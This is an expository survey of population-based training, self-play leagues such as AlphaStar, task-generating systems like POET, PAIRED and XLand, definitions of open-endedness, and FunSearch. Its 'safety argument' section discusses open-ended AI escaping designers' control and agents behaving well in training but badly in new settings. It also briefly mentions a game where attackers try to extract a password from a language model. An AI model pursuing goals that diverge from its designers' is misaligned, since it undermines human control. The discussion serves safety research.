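The paper's own method uses all four intervals at once, with eight agents in each group. Agents migrate between groups as in an island model, but what gets copied depends on the direction. When an agent from a slower group beats one from a faster group, the faster group copies the winner's weights and settings. When the faster agent wins, the slower group copies only the weights, which keeps short-sighted settings from spreading. The method had the highest score on all five tasks in the table, and it did worse when settings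 could migrate freely or when there was no migration.

Dalibard and Jaderberg's variant, FIRE PBT, instead changes how networks are scored. Networks in one group compete on current performance, while those in a second group compete on how fast they improve when trained with the first group's settings. To measure this, an extra worker copies a network from the second group, switches it to the settings of the best network in the first, and trains it for a while. A network with a high learning rate and a mediocre score can therefore survive if it improves quickly once the rate drops. When the worker's network outperforms its rival in the first group, the rival copies its weights. Larger populations can have further groups, each scored by how well it prepares networks for the next.

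FIRE PBT assumes that, of two networks with similar scores and settings, the one improving faster will end up better. On ImageNet, its schedules reached 76.5% accuracy, almost the same as the hand-tuned schedule. But a search with 50 networks used about 200 core-days on Google's AI chips, compared with 4 for a single training run. The case for FIRE PBT is stronger where no hand-tuned schedule exists. On two simulated walking tasks, it learned faster and scored higher than both PBT and random search, though with only three experiments per method.

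### Choosing settings more cleverly

Small populations have few chances to find good settings by random changes. *Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits* (Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts, 2020) introduced PB2, which replaces the random changes with *Bayesian optimization*, using a statistical model of earlier results to choose what to try next. With four agents, PB2 beat random search on all four control tasks, while PBT lost to random search on three of them. With 16 agents on one of the tasks, both methods reached top scores, but PB2 did so more efficiently.

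PB2 came with a mathematical argument that it would approach the best possible final performance. If F_t is the score after interval t, the gains from all T intervals add up to the total improvement:

(F₁ − F₀) + (F₂ − F₁) + … + (F_T − F_{T−1}) = F_T − F₀

Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *To be greedy, or not to be*, found a flaw in the argument that making each gain as large as possible also maximizes the final score. The argument holds if one chooses the entire schedule at once, but PB2 chooses one interval at a time, and each choice affects what later intervals can gain. PB2 is therefore guaranteed only to approach the results of the greedy schedule, which may not be the best one.

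They also compared five variants of PBT in experiments reported in full in Chebykin (2026), *Efficient Evolutionary Hyperparameter Optimization for Deep Learning*. In classifying pictures of clothing, the variants with the most effective Bayesian search cut the learning rate fastest and took an early lead. Ordinary PBT later overtook them, and FIRE PBT, the slowest starter, finished first. On simulated movement tasks, the Bayesian variants usually did better and FIRE PBT often did poorly. No variant was best overall, and the ranking also changed with the population size and the number of selection rounds.

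### Restarts

The length of the interval between selections matters a lot, yet Chebykin notes that none of the papers that introduced the variants explains how to choose it. Trying several lengths separately requires several full searches. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) instead tries them in turn within one search. It starts with intervals of 1% of the training budget, restarts when progress stalls, and doubles the interval at each restart. The short early intervals produce quick gains, and the longer ones give population members that improve slowly at first more time.

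*Bayesian Generational Population-Based Training* (2022) also used restarts, but trained its new networks to imitate the old ones, which requires a procedure designed for each kind of task. The 2025 method changes the weights directly, shrinking them to a fifth of their size and adding random noise, so that a network keeps some of what it has learned but can move away from its current solution. Half the population starts again with entirely random weights, in case the old ones can't lead to a better solution.

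On eight image and movement tasks, with a budget of eight full training runs, the restarting method did significantly better on average than random search and two more advanced tuning methods, ASHA and SMAC3. The five earlier PBT variants were each given four times the compute, to try four interval lengths and keep the best for each task. The restarting method still beat four of them. The fifth, the 2022 method, scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Performance dropped sharply when Chebykin and colleagues kept the interval constant across restarts. It also dropped when they copied the weights unchanged or replaced them all with random ones.

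### Where it is used

PBT has remained popular mainly in reinforcement learning. DeepMind used it in the game-playing agents of 2018 and 2019 and later in XLand. Doulazmi and colleagues cite more recent uses in a 2022 project on simulated humanoid football and a 2025 paper, *Robust autonomy emerges from self-play*. Parker-Holder and colleagues mention the self-driving car company Waymo as an industrial user. The software library Ray includes a ready-made version, and Ray's *Visualizing Population Based Training (PBT) Hyperparameter Optimization* demonstrates it with an example.

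Most researchers still seem to tune by hand. Chebykin informally surveyed people presenting posters at AI conferences, and the vast majority had chosen their settings by trying values until something worked. He plausibly suggests that this is because advanced methods often require restructuring the training code and papers rarely show how much a user would gain in practice. For the largest models, population-based training is too expensive even with only eight parallel runs. Chebykin expects developers to tune smaller models instead and work out how to transfer the settings to larger ones.

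## 2018 to 2019: populations of opponents in games

Population-based training ranks networks by their scores on a fixed task. A competitive game has no such score, because an agent's results depend on its opponents. The simplest way to supply opponents is *self-play*, in which an agent trains against copies of itself, so its opponents are always about as strong as it is. Self-play has worked very well in chess and Go, but in some games it can go on forever without producing a better player.

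### Going in circles

Suppose an agent for rock-paper-scissors starts out always playing rock. Training against itself, it learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, so after three rounds of training it is back where it started. Each version won every game against the one before, so a chart of those results would look like steady progress.

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe when this happens. Let φ(v, w) measure how well agent v does against agent w, with positive values for wins. A game is *transitive* if every agent has a rating f and only the difference in ratings matters:

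φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

In a purely *transitive* game, an agent that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones, so self-play works. In a purely *cyclic* game, φ(v, w), agent v's score against opponent w, averages zero over all opponents. Each agent's wins and losses therefore balance, and no agent is better overall than any other. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game in which both sides have the same options and one side's gain is the other's loss is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

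Most games that people play have both differences in overall skill and strategies that beat each other in a loop. In a strategy game, an early attack might beat a player who invests in the economy, that player might outgrow one who builds defenses, and the defenses might stop the early attack. A game with such loops is called *non-transitive*, even though a skilled player will still beat a beginner with any of the three plans.

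### Policy-space response oracles

An agent was less likely to cycle through the same strategies if it also had to beat its earlier versions. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into a general method called *policy-space response oracles*. A *policy* is an agent's complete rule for choosing actions.

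1. Start with one policy for each player, which acts at random.
2. Play the known policies against one another and record the average results in a payoff table.
3. Use the table to choose a mixture, such as 60% of one policy and 40% of another.
4. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from that mixture. The aim is a *best response*, the policy that scores highest against it.
5. Add the new policy to the collection, fill in the missing entries in the table, and go back to step 3.

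The mixture is often a *Nash equilibrium*, which in these games is a mixture that no policy in the table can beat on average. Starting from rock, the method adds paper, which beats rock. The equilibrium is now all paper, so the method adds the best response, scissors. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is a third of each. Nothing beats that mixture, so the method stops, whereas self-play would have gone back to rock.

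Several older methods differ from this one only in step 3. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives a form of self-play, and weighting all earlier policies equally gives *fictitious play*, which dates from 1951. Lanctot and colleagues warn that agents trained only against an equilibrium may do badly in situations the equilibrium never reaches, so they give every known policy a small minimum share of the games.

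With K policies for each of n players, the table has Kⁿ entries, so 100 policies per player require 10,000 entries for two players and 100 million for four. Each new policy may also have to relearn the basics of the game. Lanctot and colleagues therefore also describe a less demanding approximation that trains a fixed number of levels in parallel, each against the levels below it, and never stores the full table.

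### Capture the Flag

In 2018, DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and players can "tag" opponents to send them back to their base. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) gave the agents only the screen image and the game's points. Each match took place on a new, randomly generated map, with teammates and opponents drawn from the population. The system tended to match players of similar skill, because agents learn little when the outcome is nearly certain.

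Each player takes about 4,500 actions in a five-minute match, so the final win or loss gives very little information about which actions helped. Agents trained on that signal alone learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own *internal rewards*, which set values for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Reinforcement learning taught the agent to collect these rewards, while population-based training copied and adjusted the rewards of agents that won more matches. Early in training, the reward for picking up the opponents' flag was high. It later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty when the opponents captured a flag both doubled.

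The researchers then held tournaments with 40 people experienced in such games, on maps that neither side had seen. A team of two humans captured on average 16 fewer flags per match than a team of two agents. An agent trained by self-play with hand-chosen rewards did not reach the level of strong human players.

The agents' advantage came partly from speed and accuracy. They responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48%. But when the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents still won more often than humans did. Jaderberg and colleagues list limitations including the difficulty of keeping the population diverse and population-based training's focus on short-term improvement.

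### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a harder test of the same idea. Two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing most of what the other is doing. DeepMind's agent, AlphaStar, first learned to imitate humans from 971,000 recorded games. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports that imitation alone placed it above 84% of ranked players. AlphaStar then trained for 44 days in a *league*, a population of agents with different roles.

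Twelve agents trained at the same time, four for each of the game's three races, which have different units and need different strategies. From time to time, each agent added a frozen copy of itself to the league, which grew to almost 900 players.

| Type of agent | Number | Opponents | Goes back to the imitation stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents (35% of games), all frozen players (50%), and past main exploiters and main agents it can no longer beat (15%) | Never |
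| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, and often their earlier versions while it is losing badly | After each copy it adds |
| League exploiter | 6 | All frozen players | 25% of the time after adding a copy |

Only the main agents have to be good at StarCraft in general. A main exploiter looks for flaws in the current main agents, and a league exploiter looks for strategies that beat the whole league. Either may rely on a trick that a prepared opponent would easily stop. Once a copy of an exploiter is in the league, the main agents have to learn to beat it. Resetting the exploiters makes them start a new search instead of refining one trick.

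The league also has to make sure that the main agents meet these tricks often enough. If agent A beats frozen player B with probability x, the league picks B as A's opponent with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)^p

where p controls how strongly the choice favors difficult opponents. Suppose a main agent beats 899 players 95% of the time and one exploiter only 10% of the time. If it picked opponents at random, it would meet the exploiter in one game out of 900 and could ignore it with almost no effect on its average. With p = 2, the exploiter's weight is 0.81 and each of the others has a weight of 0.0025, so the agent meets the exploiter in about a quarter of these games. Agents that are struggling use x(1 − x) instead, which favors opponents of about their own strength.

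Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in smaller experiments with one race and one map. The ratings below use Elo, the chess rating system, and a program that never acts is rated zero. The last column shows an agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents of the main agents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
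| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, weighted by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half weighted past players | 1,540 | 71% |

Among the training setups without exploiters, self-play alone gave nearly the highest rating, but agents trained this way forgot how to beat old opponents. Including past players as opponents prevented this without lowering the rating. Adding main exploiters to this mixture raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

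The comparison that showed a gain from exploiters probably did not use equal compute, because every exploiter is another agent to train. Also, some test opponents were league exploiters from a full run, which may favor agents trained against exploiters.

Human data mattered even more. The league improved on human strategies, but without human data the agent in these experiments reached a rating of only 149, far below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in opponent. Starting with imitation of human play raised the rating to 1,020. Penalizing the agent for straying too far from human play raised it to 1,400, and rewarding it for following strategies sampled from human games raised it to 1,540.

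For the final test, AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public matchmaking system, with limits on how fast it could act and how much of the map it could see at once.

| AlphaStar's race | Wins in the final 30 games | Rating | Share of ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level, the highest of the game's seven divisions. Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles in the training league that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so their training had not cycled through the same strategies.

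### Which kinds of variety help

A population can be varied in ways that are no use to anyone. Balduzzi and colleagues do not want to reward "agents that lose in new and surprising ways", which novelty search could do. They define *effective diversity* using the Nash equilibrium of the population, in which agent i has the share pᵢ:

d = Σ pᵢ pⱼ max(φ(wᵢ, wⱼ), 0), summed over all pairs i and j

Agents outside the equilibrium have a share of zero and add nothing to d. If one agent beats all the others, it makes up the whole equilibrium and d is zero. For rock, paper and scissors, with a win worth 1, d is 1/3. Adding more copies of scissors, however many, leaves d at 1/3 because the copies split one share.

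To increase this kind of diversity, Balduzzi and colleagues train each agent in the equilibrium only against opponents it already beats or ties with. In rock-paper-scissors, if rock practices against paper, it becomes more like scissors, and if all three agents work on their weaknesses, they drift toward one another. Main agents in AlphaStar's league concentrate on the opponents that beat them, but their training is meant to produce one robust player per race, and the variety comes from the exploiters and the human data.

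Balduzzi and colleagues tried their method on two games with strong cycles. One was Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides ten coins among three areas, and whoever has more coins in an area wins it. With the same amount of training, the new method produced stronger populations than self-play, fictitious play or training against the ordinary equilibrium. The comparison left out the computation used for the matches that fill the payoff table. Self-play came last when only its final agent counted, but it slightly outperformed two of the other three methods on Blotto when all its agents did. Much of its weakness on Blotto therefore came from discarding earlier agents.

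### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that how large a population has to be depends on how good its members already are. They describe a game's strategies as a shape arranged by skill, with the best at the top. The width at each height shows how many strategies beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at both ends and wide in the middle, like a spinning top, because there are few ways to lose to everyone and few ways to play almost perfectly, but many ways to be mediocre.

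In a simplified version of the theory, strategies form layers, and every strategy in one layer beats everything in the layers below. An agent that trains against a single opponent can cycle within a layer forever, as in rock-paper-scissors. If the population contains every strategy in the layer, a newcomer that beats them all must come from a higher one. A population therefore needs the most members at the layer with the most strategies, and can shrink as it improves beyond that layer.

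The middle can be extremely wide. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Each strategy in the cycle uses its early moves as a code to identify itself. The two players then look up which strategy is supposed to win and play accordingly. No person would play like this, but a learning algorithm may move among weak strategies that humans never try.

To test the theory, the researchers built simplified versions of nine real games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II. For most of them, they used standard search programs to collect about a thousand agents of varying strength. All nine games had the expected shape. The researchers then simulated training by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest agent that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled through the same strategies. Larger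 ones improved more before they also got stuck, and almost all populations above a critical size reached the best strategies.

The theory gives no practical way to calculate that critical size, because that would require exploring the whole game. It also doesn't apply to every game. In one artificial game made up entirely of cycles, no population was large enough, while in a purely transitive game, a single agent was enough. But the theory offers an explanation for why AlphaStar depended on human data. Imitation starts the agents above much of the wide middle, where they would otherwise need a far larger population.

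### Weaknesses that remained

Agents trained against a population learn to handle only the strategies it contains. Their scores depend on their opponents, so a weakness that no opponent attacks doesn't lower an agent's score. Balduzzi and colleagues note that an agent that seems inferior may belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed. For example, rock seems inferior to someone who has seen only rock and paper, because they don't know that rock beats scissors.

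DeepMind tested the Capture the Flag agents for such weaknesses by asking two professional game testers to play repeatedly against the same pair of agents. On one fixed, complex map, the testers could win consistently after six hours of practice. They drew maps of the routes the agents usually took and coordinated their own runs to avoid them. When the map changed every game, as it had in training, the testers won only 25% of games and drew 6.3%. Jaderberg and colleagues had also measured human players' win rates in ordinary tournaments, but those did not reveal this weakness.

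AlphaStar's public games could not have revealed a weakness of this kind either, because its opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar and had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues say that the results do not directly measure how exploitable it would be under repeated play. OpenAI Five, a system for the team game Dota 2, beat a professional team and 99.4% of online players, but Czarnecki and colleagues report that human players found exploits in it.

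Better exploiters may find more of these problems before humans do. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* gives exploiters specific goals and reports that they were much better than AlphaStar's at finding weaknesses in both the main agent and the league. This suggests that AlphaStar's exploiters could miss many weaknesses. Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025) warn in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, citing earlier research, that even agents able to defeat world champions may adapt poorly to new or adversarial opponents.

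### Language models that write the players

Training a neural network by self-play can take a very large number of games. Dharna and colleagues instead had a language model write each player as a program and then, given the result of a match, write a better program. The language model can replace a player's whole strategy in one step, whereas a small change to a network's weights usually gives a similar strategy.

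Three versions of the method were tested on Car Tag, in which a fast car that turns badly chases a slower one that can turn freely. The first kept a single program for each side and tried to improve it. The second used a form of novelty search. The third combined the two in a variant of MAP-Elites. It used the language model to check whether a new program was different enough from those in the archive, so nobody had to choose features in advance.

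The combined version was the only one with strong programs on both sides, but the differences were not statistically significant. A control that asked the model for another program without showing it any results also produced excellent pursuers. Dharna and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned good solutions from textbooks and public code. In a second game, in which attackers try to get a password out of a language model, the control did much worse than the methods that used feedback. Competition seems to help more when the model hasn't already learned a good solution.

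Later work includes *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), which uses language models to generate readable policies for games with several agents. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses Core War, a programming game from 1984 that is much like Tierra. In Core War, small programs called warriors share a memory and can make their opponents crash by overwriting their code. The last warrior running wins.

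Kumar and colleagues first had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, evolve a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied with 96% of the human-written ones, but the average evolved warrior beat or tied with only 28%, because most had learned to beat few opponents other than the one they evolved against.

In the full method, each round uses MAP-Elites to evolve a new warrior against all the previous winners, which stay unchanged. The researchers ran it from 96 different starting warriors. Over the rounds, the new warriors beat or tied a growing share of human-written opponents they had never met, and one of the best beat or tied about 85% of them. Training against the last ten winners instead of only the latest reduced the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%. Replacing the MAP-Elites grid with a single cell, so that only one warrior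 survived at a time, made the search noticeably worse.

The winners from separate runs also became more alike in how they performed against different opponents, although their code stayed as varied as before. The effect was weak and appeared only across many runs. One would expect this if Core War is shaped like a spinning top, with fewer distinct ways to play well than to play badly. Additional runs would then find fewer new strategies as the warriors improved, even if their code looked different.

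## 2019 to 2024: systems that generate their own tasks

AlphaStar's opponents kept changing, but the game was always StarCraft II. Once a population has mastered a fixed task, it has nothing more to learn from it, however many agents it contains. From 2019, researchers tried to remove this limit with systems that generated new tasks as their agents improved. Hillis had done something similar in 1990, but his evolving tests only supplied new inputs for the same sorting task.

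Picking useful tasks is harder than making new ones, because most random tasks are either too easy to teach an agent anything or so hard that the agent never earns a reward to learn from.

### POET: terrains and walkers

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) evolved obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. A short list of numbers specifies the width of each course's gaps, the height of its stumps and stairs, and the roughness of its ground. Each course has its own neural network to control the walker.

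1. Start with flat ground and one untrained walker.
2. Train each walker on its own terrain. POET tests 512 slightly altered copies of the network and shifts the weights toward the copies that scored well.
3. From time to time, copy terrains whose walkers score at least 200, and change the copies at random, for example by widening the gaps.
4. Test each new terrain with the walker from its parent terrain. If the walker scores below 50, the terrain is too hard, and if it scores above 300, too easy. Discard both kinds, and give priority to terrains unlike those that already exist.
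5. When there are more than 20 terrains, remove the oldest.
6. Regularly try every walker on every other terrain. If a visitor outscores the resident, a copy of the visitor takes over.

POET keeps some terrains that no walker can solve yet, where solving a terrain means reaching the far end and scoring at least 230. An earlier method, minimal criterion coevolution, kept a maze only if an existing agent could solve it.

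The last step, transfer, can unexpectedly improve a walker's performance on easier terrain. In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle along on its knees. The system then made a copy of the terrain with small stumps added, where the kneeling walker kept stumbling until it learned to stand up and jump. The system later copied the standing walker back to the flat terrain, where it eventually scored 349. The kneeling walker scored 309 after the same amount of training without transfer.

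Wang and colleagues tested whether simpler methods could solve the terrains that POET had produced and solved. Training new walkers directly on three of these terrains failed; the best scores from five attempts on each were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. Falling carried a 100-point penalty, so these walkers learned to stop in front of difficult obstacles. Training on a gradual sequence of terrains, from flat ground up to the target, often worked for the easiest of three difficulty classes but not for the other two.

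The gradual sequence had as many training steps as POET had spent on the lineage that solved the target. That budget excluded POET's unsuccessful branches, so a full POET run used more compute. The targets were also terrains that POET had already solved, which biases the comparison in POET's favor.

To test the effect of transfer, the researchers ran POET three times with transfer switched off. None of these runs solved a terrain in the hardest class, but all three normal runs did. The experiment shows that transfer helps a population reach harder terrains. It does not show that any particular terrain is impossible without transfer, because each run makes its own terrains.

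Each full run took about ten days on 256 processor cores. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, reports that the original still had trouble balancing creativity and optimization. POET can produce only obstacles that its list of numbers can describe, so it must stop once its walkers can cross every terrain those numbers allow.

### PAIRED: choosing tasks by regret

Someone has to choose POET's cut-offs of 50 and 300 by hand. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) replaced them with *regret*, the difference between the best score an agent could have achieved on a task and the score it achieved.

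In their method, PAIRED, one network builds mazes by placing the walls, the starting point and the goal. If it earned a reward whenever the agent failed, it would simply wall off the goal. PAIRED therefore adds a second agent, the *antagonist*, and compares its score with that of the agent in training, the *protagonist*:

regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

The antagonist stands in for the best possible player, whose score nobody knows. Suppose a score of 1 is perfect and slower solutions score less (the numbers are invented):

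| Maze | Antagonist | Protagonist | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| One long wall | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Many winding corridors | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maze builder and the antagonist both learn to increase regret, so the builder favors the maze with one long wall. An impossible maze produces no regret, and the winding corridors produce less than the single wall because even the antagonist is slow there. Once the protagonist learns to get around the wall, the builder has to find a harder maze.

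Dennis and colleagues then tested the protagonists on human-designed mazes. The protagonists solved 40% of trials in a labyrinth and 18% in a harder maze. Agents whose maze builder was rewarded when they failed solved 10% and 0%, and agents trained on randomly placed obstacles solved none.

A solvable maze also has zero regret by the same formula if neither agent can solve it. PAIRED can therefore miss a useful task until the antagonist makes some progress on it. Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist minimizes its worst-case regret if all three networks reach an equilibrium, but they note that training several agents together does not always produce one.

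### XLand: millions of games

The walkers and maze agents each trained on a single kind of task. Even AlphaZero, which beat champion programs at chess, shogi and Go, trained separately on each game, according to DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021). DeepMind designed its XLand system to train agents that could play games they had never seen.

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated 3D world with ramps, movable objects and up to three players. The system builds games by combining simple relations, such as "hold the purple sphere" or "see the opponent". For example, a goal might be to stand near a yellow sphere while watching an opponent. These combinations allow more than 10³⁷ two-player games, and a small map has more than 10¹⁶ possible layouts.

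To decide whether a proposed task is worth training on, the system plays it ten times with the agent and ten times with a player that acts at random. It accepts the task only if all of these hold:

- The agent rarely gets a high score, so it has something left to learn.
- The agent usually beats the random player by some margin, so its actions make a difference.
- The random player does badly.

Scores run from 0 to 900. One possible setting rejects a task if the agent ever scores above 450, if it fails to beat the random player by 2 points in all ten tries, or if the random player averages 5 or more. The best cut-offs change as agents improve, so each agent has its own set, which population-based training adjusts.

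Stooke and colleagues also had to compare agents that play millions of different games. An average score could hide complete failure on some games, so they used each agent's 10th, 20th and 50th percentile scores across games. In the later stages, one agent replaced another only if it was at least as good on all three and better on at least one.

Training went through five generations. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one, which also joined the pool of opponents. An agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games and 3.4 million different tasks in 200 billion training steps.

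The final agent earned some reward on 95% of held-out tasks, and the rest were impossible even for humans. This is a low bar, since meeting the goal for a single moment counts. The agent's median score, 112% of a reference set by earlier agents, is more informative. The agent also played versions of Capture the Flag and hide-and-seek, which had not appeared in training. When a task needed a ramp and the world had none, the agent threw objects around until a slab landed against a ledge, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues leave open whether it had been looking for a way up or moving things at random because it was stuck.

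Choosing the tasks mattered more than evolving the population. Removing the task filter lowered the 10th-percentile score by about 65%. Replacing population-based training with eight agents whose settings were chosen separately lowered the best agent's score by about 20%.

The successor, AdA, had 25 billion task variants to train on and learned to improve over repeated attempts at a new task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) compares it with human players on 30 hand-designed, held-out tasks. AdA improved with more attempts on over 80% of its test tasks, and on most of the 30 it improved about as quickly as the humans. But after about a month of training, new abilities became rarer. Larger networks and more tasks both helped, so network size and task variety had both limited progress.

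### AI-generating algorithms

In 2019, Jeff Clune, one of POET's creators, argued that most AI researchers try to discover the components of intelligence one at a time and hope to assemble them later. Instead, he proposed an *AI-generating algorithm* that would search for general intelligence directly by learning the network's design, the way it learns and the tasks it learns from. POET was an early attempt at generating the tasks.

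Clune's case rested partly on the history of machine learning, in which learned components had repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones. Another argument is that it's hard to predict which ideas will pay off. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) point out in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that the AI community failed to see the potential of deep neural networks for many years, so a search over AI designs would have to explore widely.

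Biological evolution shows that an undirected search can produce general intelligence. But it is a single example that took more than a billion years, and we can't infer from it how much computation an algorithm could save.

### What counts as open-ended

By the early 2020s, researchers called many systems open-ended but did not agree on what the term meant. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, proposed a definition based on an observer who watches a system's outputs and tries to predict the next ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting output T after seeing the first t outputs, and let E denote the average over random outcomes.

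The system is *novel* if, for every t and every T > t, there is a later product T′ > T with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words, an observer who stops learning will always meet something more surprising later on. The system is *learnable* if, for every T and all t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

which means that seeing more of the earlier products always makes a later one easier to predict. An open-ended system is both novel and learnable.

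A television showing random static fails the novelty requirement because the observer soon learns how often each shade appears, and after that no frame is harder to predict than any other. If someone keeps switching to unrelated channels, each change may be a surprise, but the system isn't learnable because the earlier channels don't help to predict the next one.

Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended for human experts. Its products are the successive versions of the program, which play moves that professionals would consider unlikely. People who study the games do better against the program, although later versions still beat them. The argument is informal, with no measured prediction errors. Perfect play exists in Go, so the novelty can't continue forever. The definition allows for this by letting a system be open-ended up to a time limit, which for AdA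 was about a month.

Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the observer. A perfect Go player would find nothing new in AlphaGo's play, while an average player would at some point stop learning from it. Critics of such definitions say this makes open-endedness subjective. Hughes and colleagues reply that once the observer is fixed, anyone can measure how well that observer predicts the system.

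### Does superhuman intelligence require it?

Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman AI must be able to make discoveries no human could, and that a model can't learn to do this from a fixed collection of human data alone. Such data rarely records how people made their discoveries. A system would have to propose ideas, test them and learn from the results, as scientists do.

One objection is that any superhuman AI will have learned from a finite amount of data, so in principle a fixed dataset could be enough. Hughes and colleagues accept this but doubt that anyone could efficiently collect the right data in advance. Another objection is that developers retrain language models on new data, including conversations with users, so the data isn't really fixed. Hughes and colleagues treat retraining as a possible route to open-endedness rather than a counterexample.

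The definition also creates a harder problem. If an AI's discoveries became too advanced for people to understand, it would no longer be learnable, and so no longer open-ended, for human observers, but it could still be superhuman. The paper makes a stronger case that superhuman AI needs to keep discovering things than that humans must be able to understand the discoveries. Hughes and colleagues do want humans to understand them, partly for safety.

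### The safety argument

Ecoffet and colleagues warned in 2020 that open-ended systems would be especially hard to control. They distinguished between what the designer wants, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents pursue. The reward in ordinary training is usually a direct attempt to express the designer's goal, whereas in an open-ended search it is more like a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to that goal.

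Biological evolution shows how far the behavior a process produces can differ from what the process rewards. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, yet humans use birth control and overeat. An agent with its own goals could likewise behave well in training and badly in a new environment. Ecoffet and colleagues also think this gap can be good, since much of what people value, such as art and justice, goes beyond evolution's "goal". It is therefore unclear whether designers should always try to close it.

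Attempts to control living systems have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but when people released cane toads in Australia to control a pest, the toads damaged the ecosystem and left the pest unaffected. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim that open-ended systems are impossible to control, and they therefore proposed experiments to find out how predictable these systems are. Researchers could split one run into several copies with different random events and measure how far the copies drift apart. They could also try to fill chosen cells of a MAP-Elites grid without ever finding good solutions for a list of forbidden cells.

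The later systems addressed only part of this. PAIRED and XLand control task difficulty, but they don't ensure that agents learn only safe behavior. Hughes and colleagues suggest using language models, which have learned from human writing, to steer a search toward things people find interesting. They still call it an open problem to direct such a system toward a goal without making it less open-ended. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) similarly concludes that guidance can stop working as the system changes, so people have to keep updating it.

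## 2023 to 2025: language models that rewrite programs

Earlier systems made changes at random, such as flipping bits in Tierra's programs or altering the numbers that described POET's terrains. In the systems of 2023 to 2025, a language model writes each change, while the rest of the selection loop looks much as it did in the 1990s.

A random change to ordinary code usually breaks it. Researchers who evolved programs therefore had to define by hand which changes to allow, and a good set for one problem might not suit the next. A language model is trained on large amounts of human-written code, so its edits are usually valid and often use ideas that worked elsewhere. If a route planner is slow, the model may change it to store distances it has already calculated, an improvement that random edits would almost never produce. However, a call to a language model takes far more computation than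 a random change, so the method is worthwhile only if it needs far fewer tries.

### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced DeepMind's FunSearch and tested it on the cap set problem. The problem is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a grid with three positions in each dimension so that no three lie on a line, including lines that leave one side of the grid and re-enter on the other. The answer is four of the nine points in two dimensions, but it was unknown in eight dimensions, where the grid has 6,561 points.

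FunSearch doesn't look for the points directly. A fixed program, written by the researchers, adds points one at a time, always taking the one with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. The language model writes only the function that sets the priorities:

1. FunSearch picks an island at random and draws two programs from it, favoring high scores and short code.
2. The prompt shows the worse program as version 0 and the better one as version 1, followed by the first line of version 2. The language model writes the rest.
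3. FunSearch runs the new function and discards it if it fails. Otherwise, the function joins the same island with its score.
4. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each of them from the best program on a surviving island.

Within an island, FunSearch groups programs with identical scores on every input and picks a group before it picks a program. This keeps many copies of one solution from crowding out the rest.

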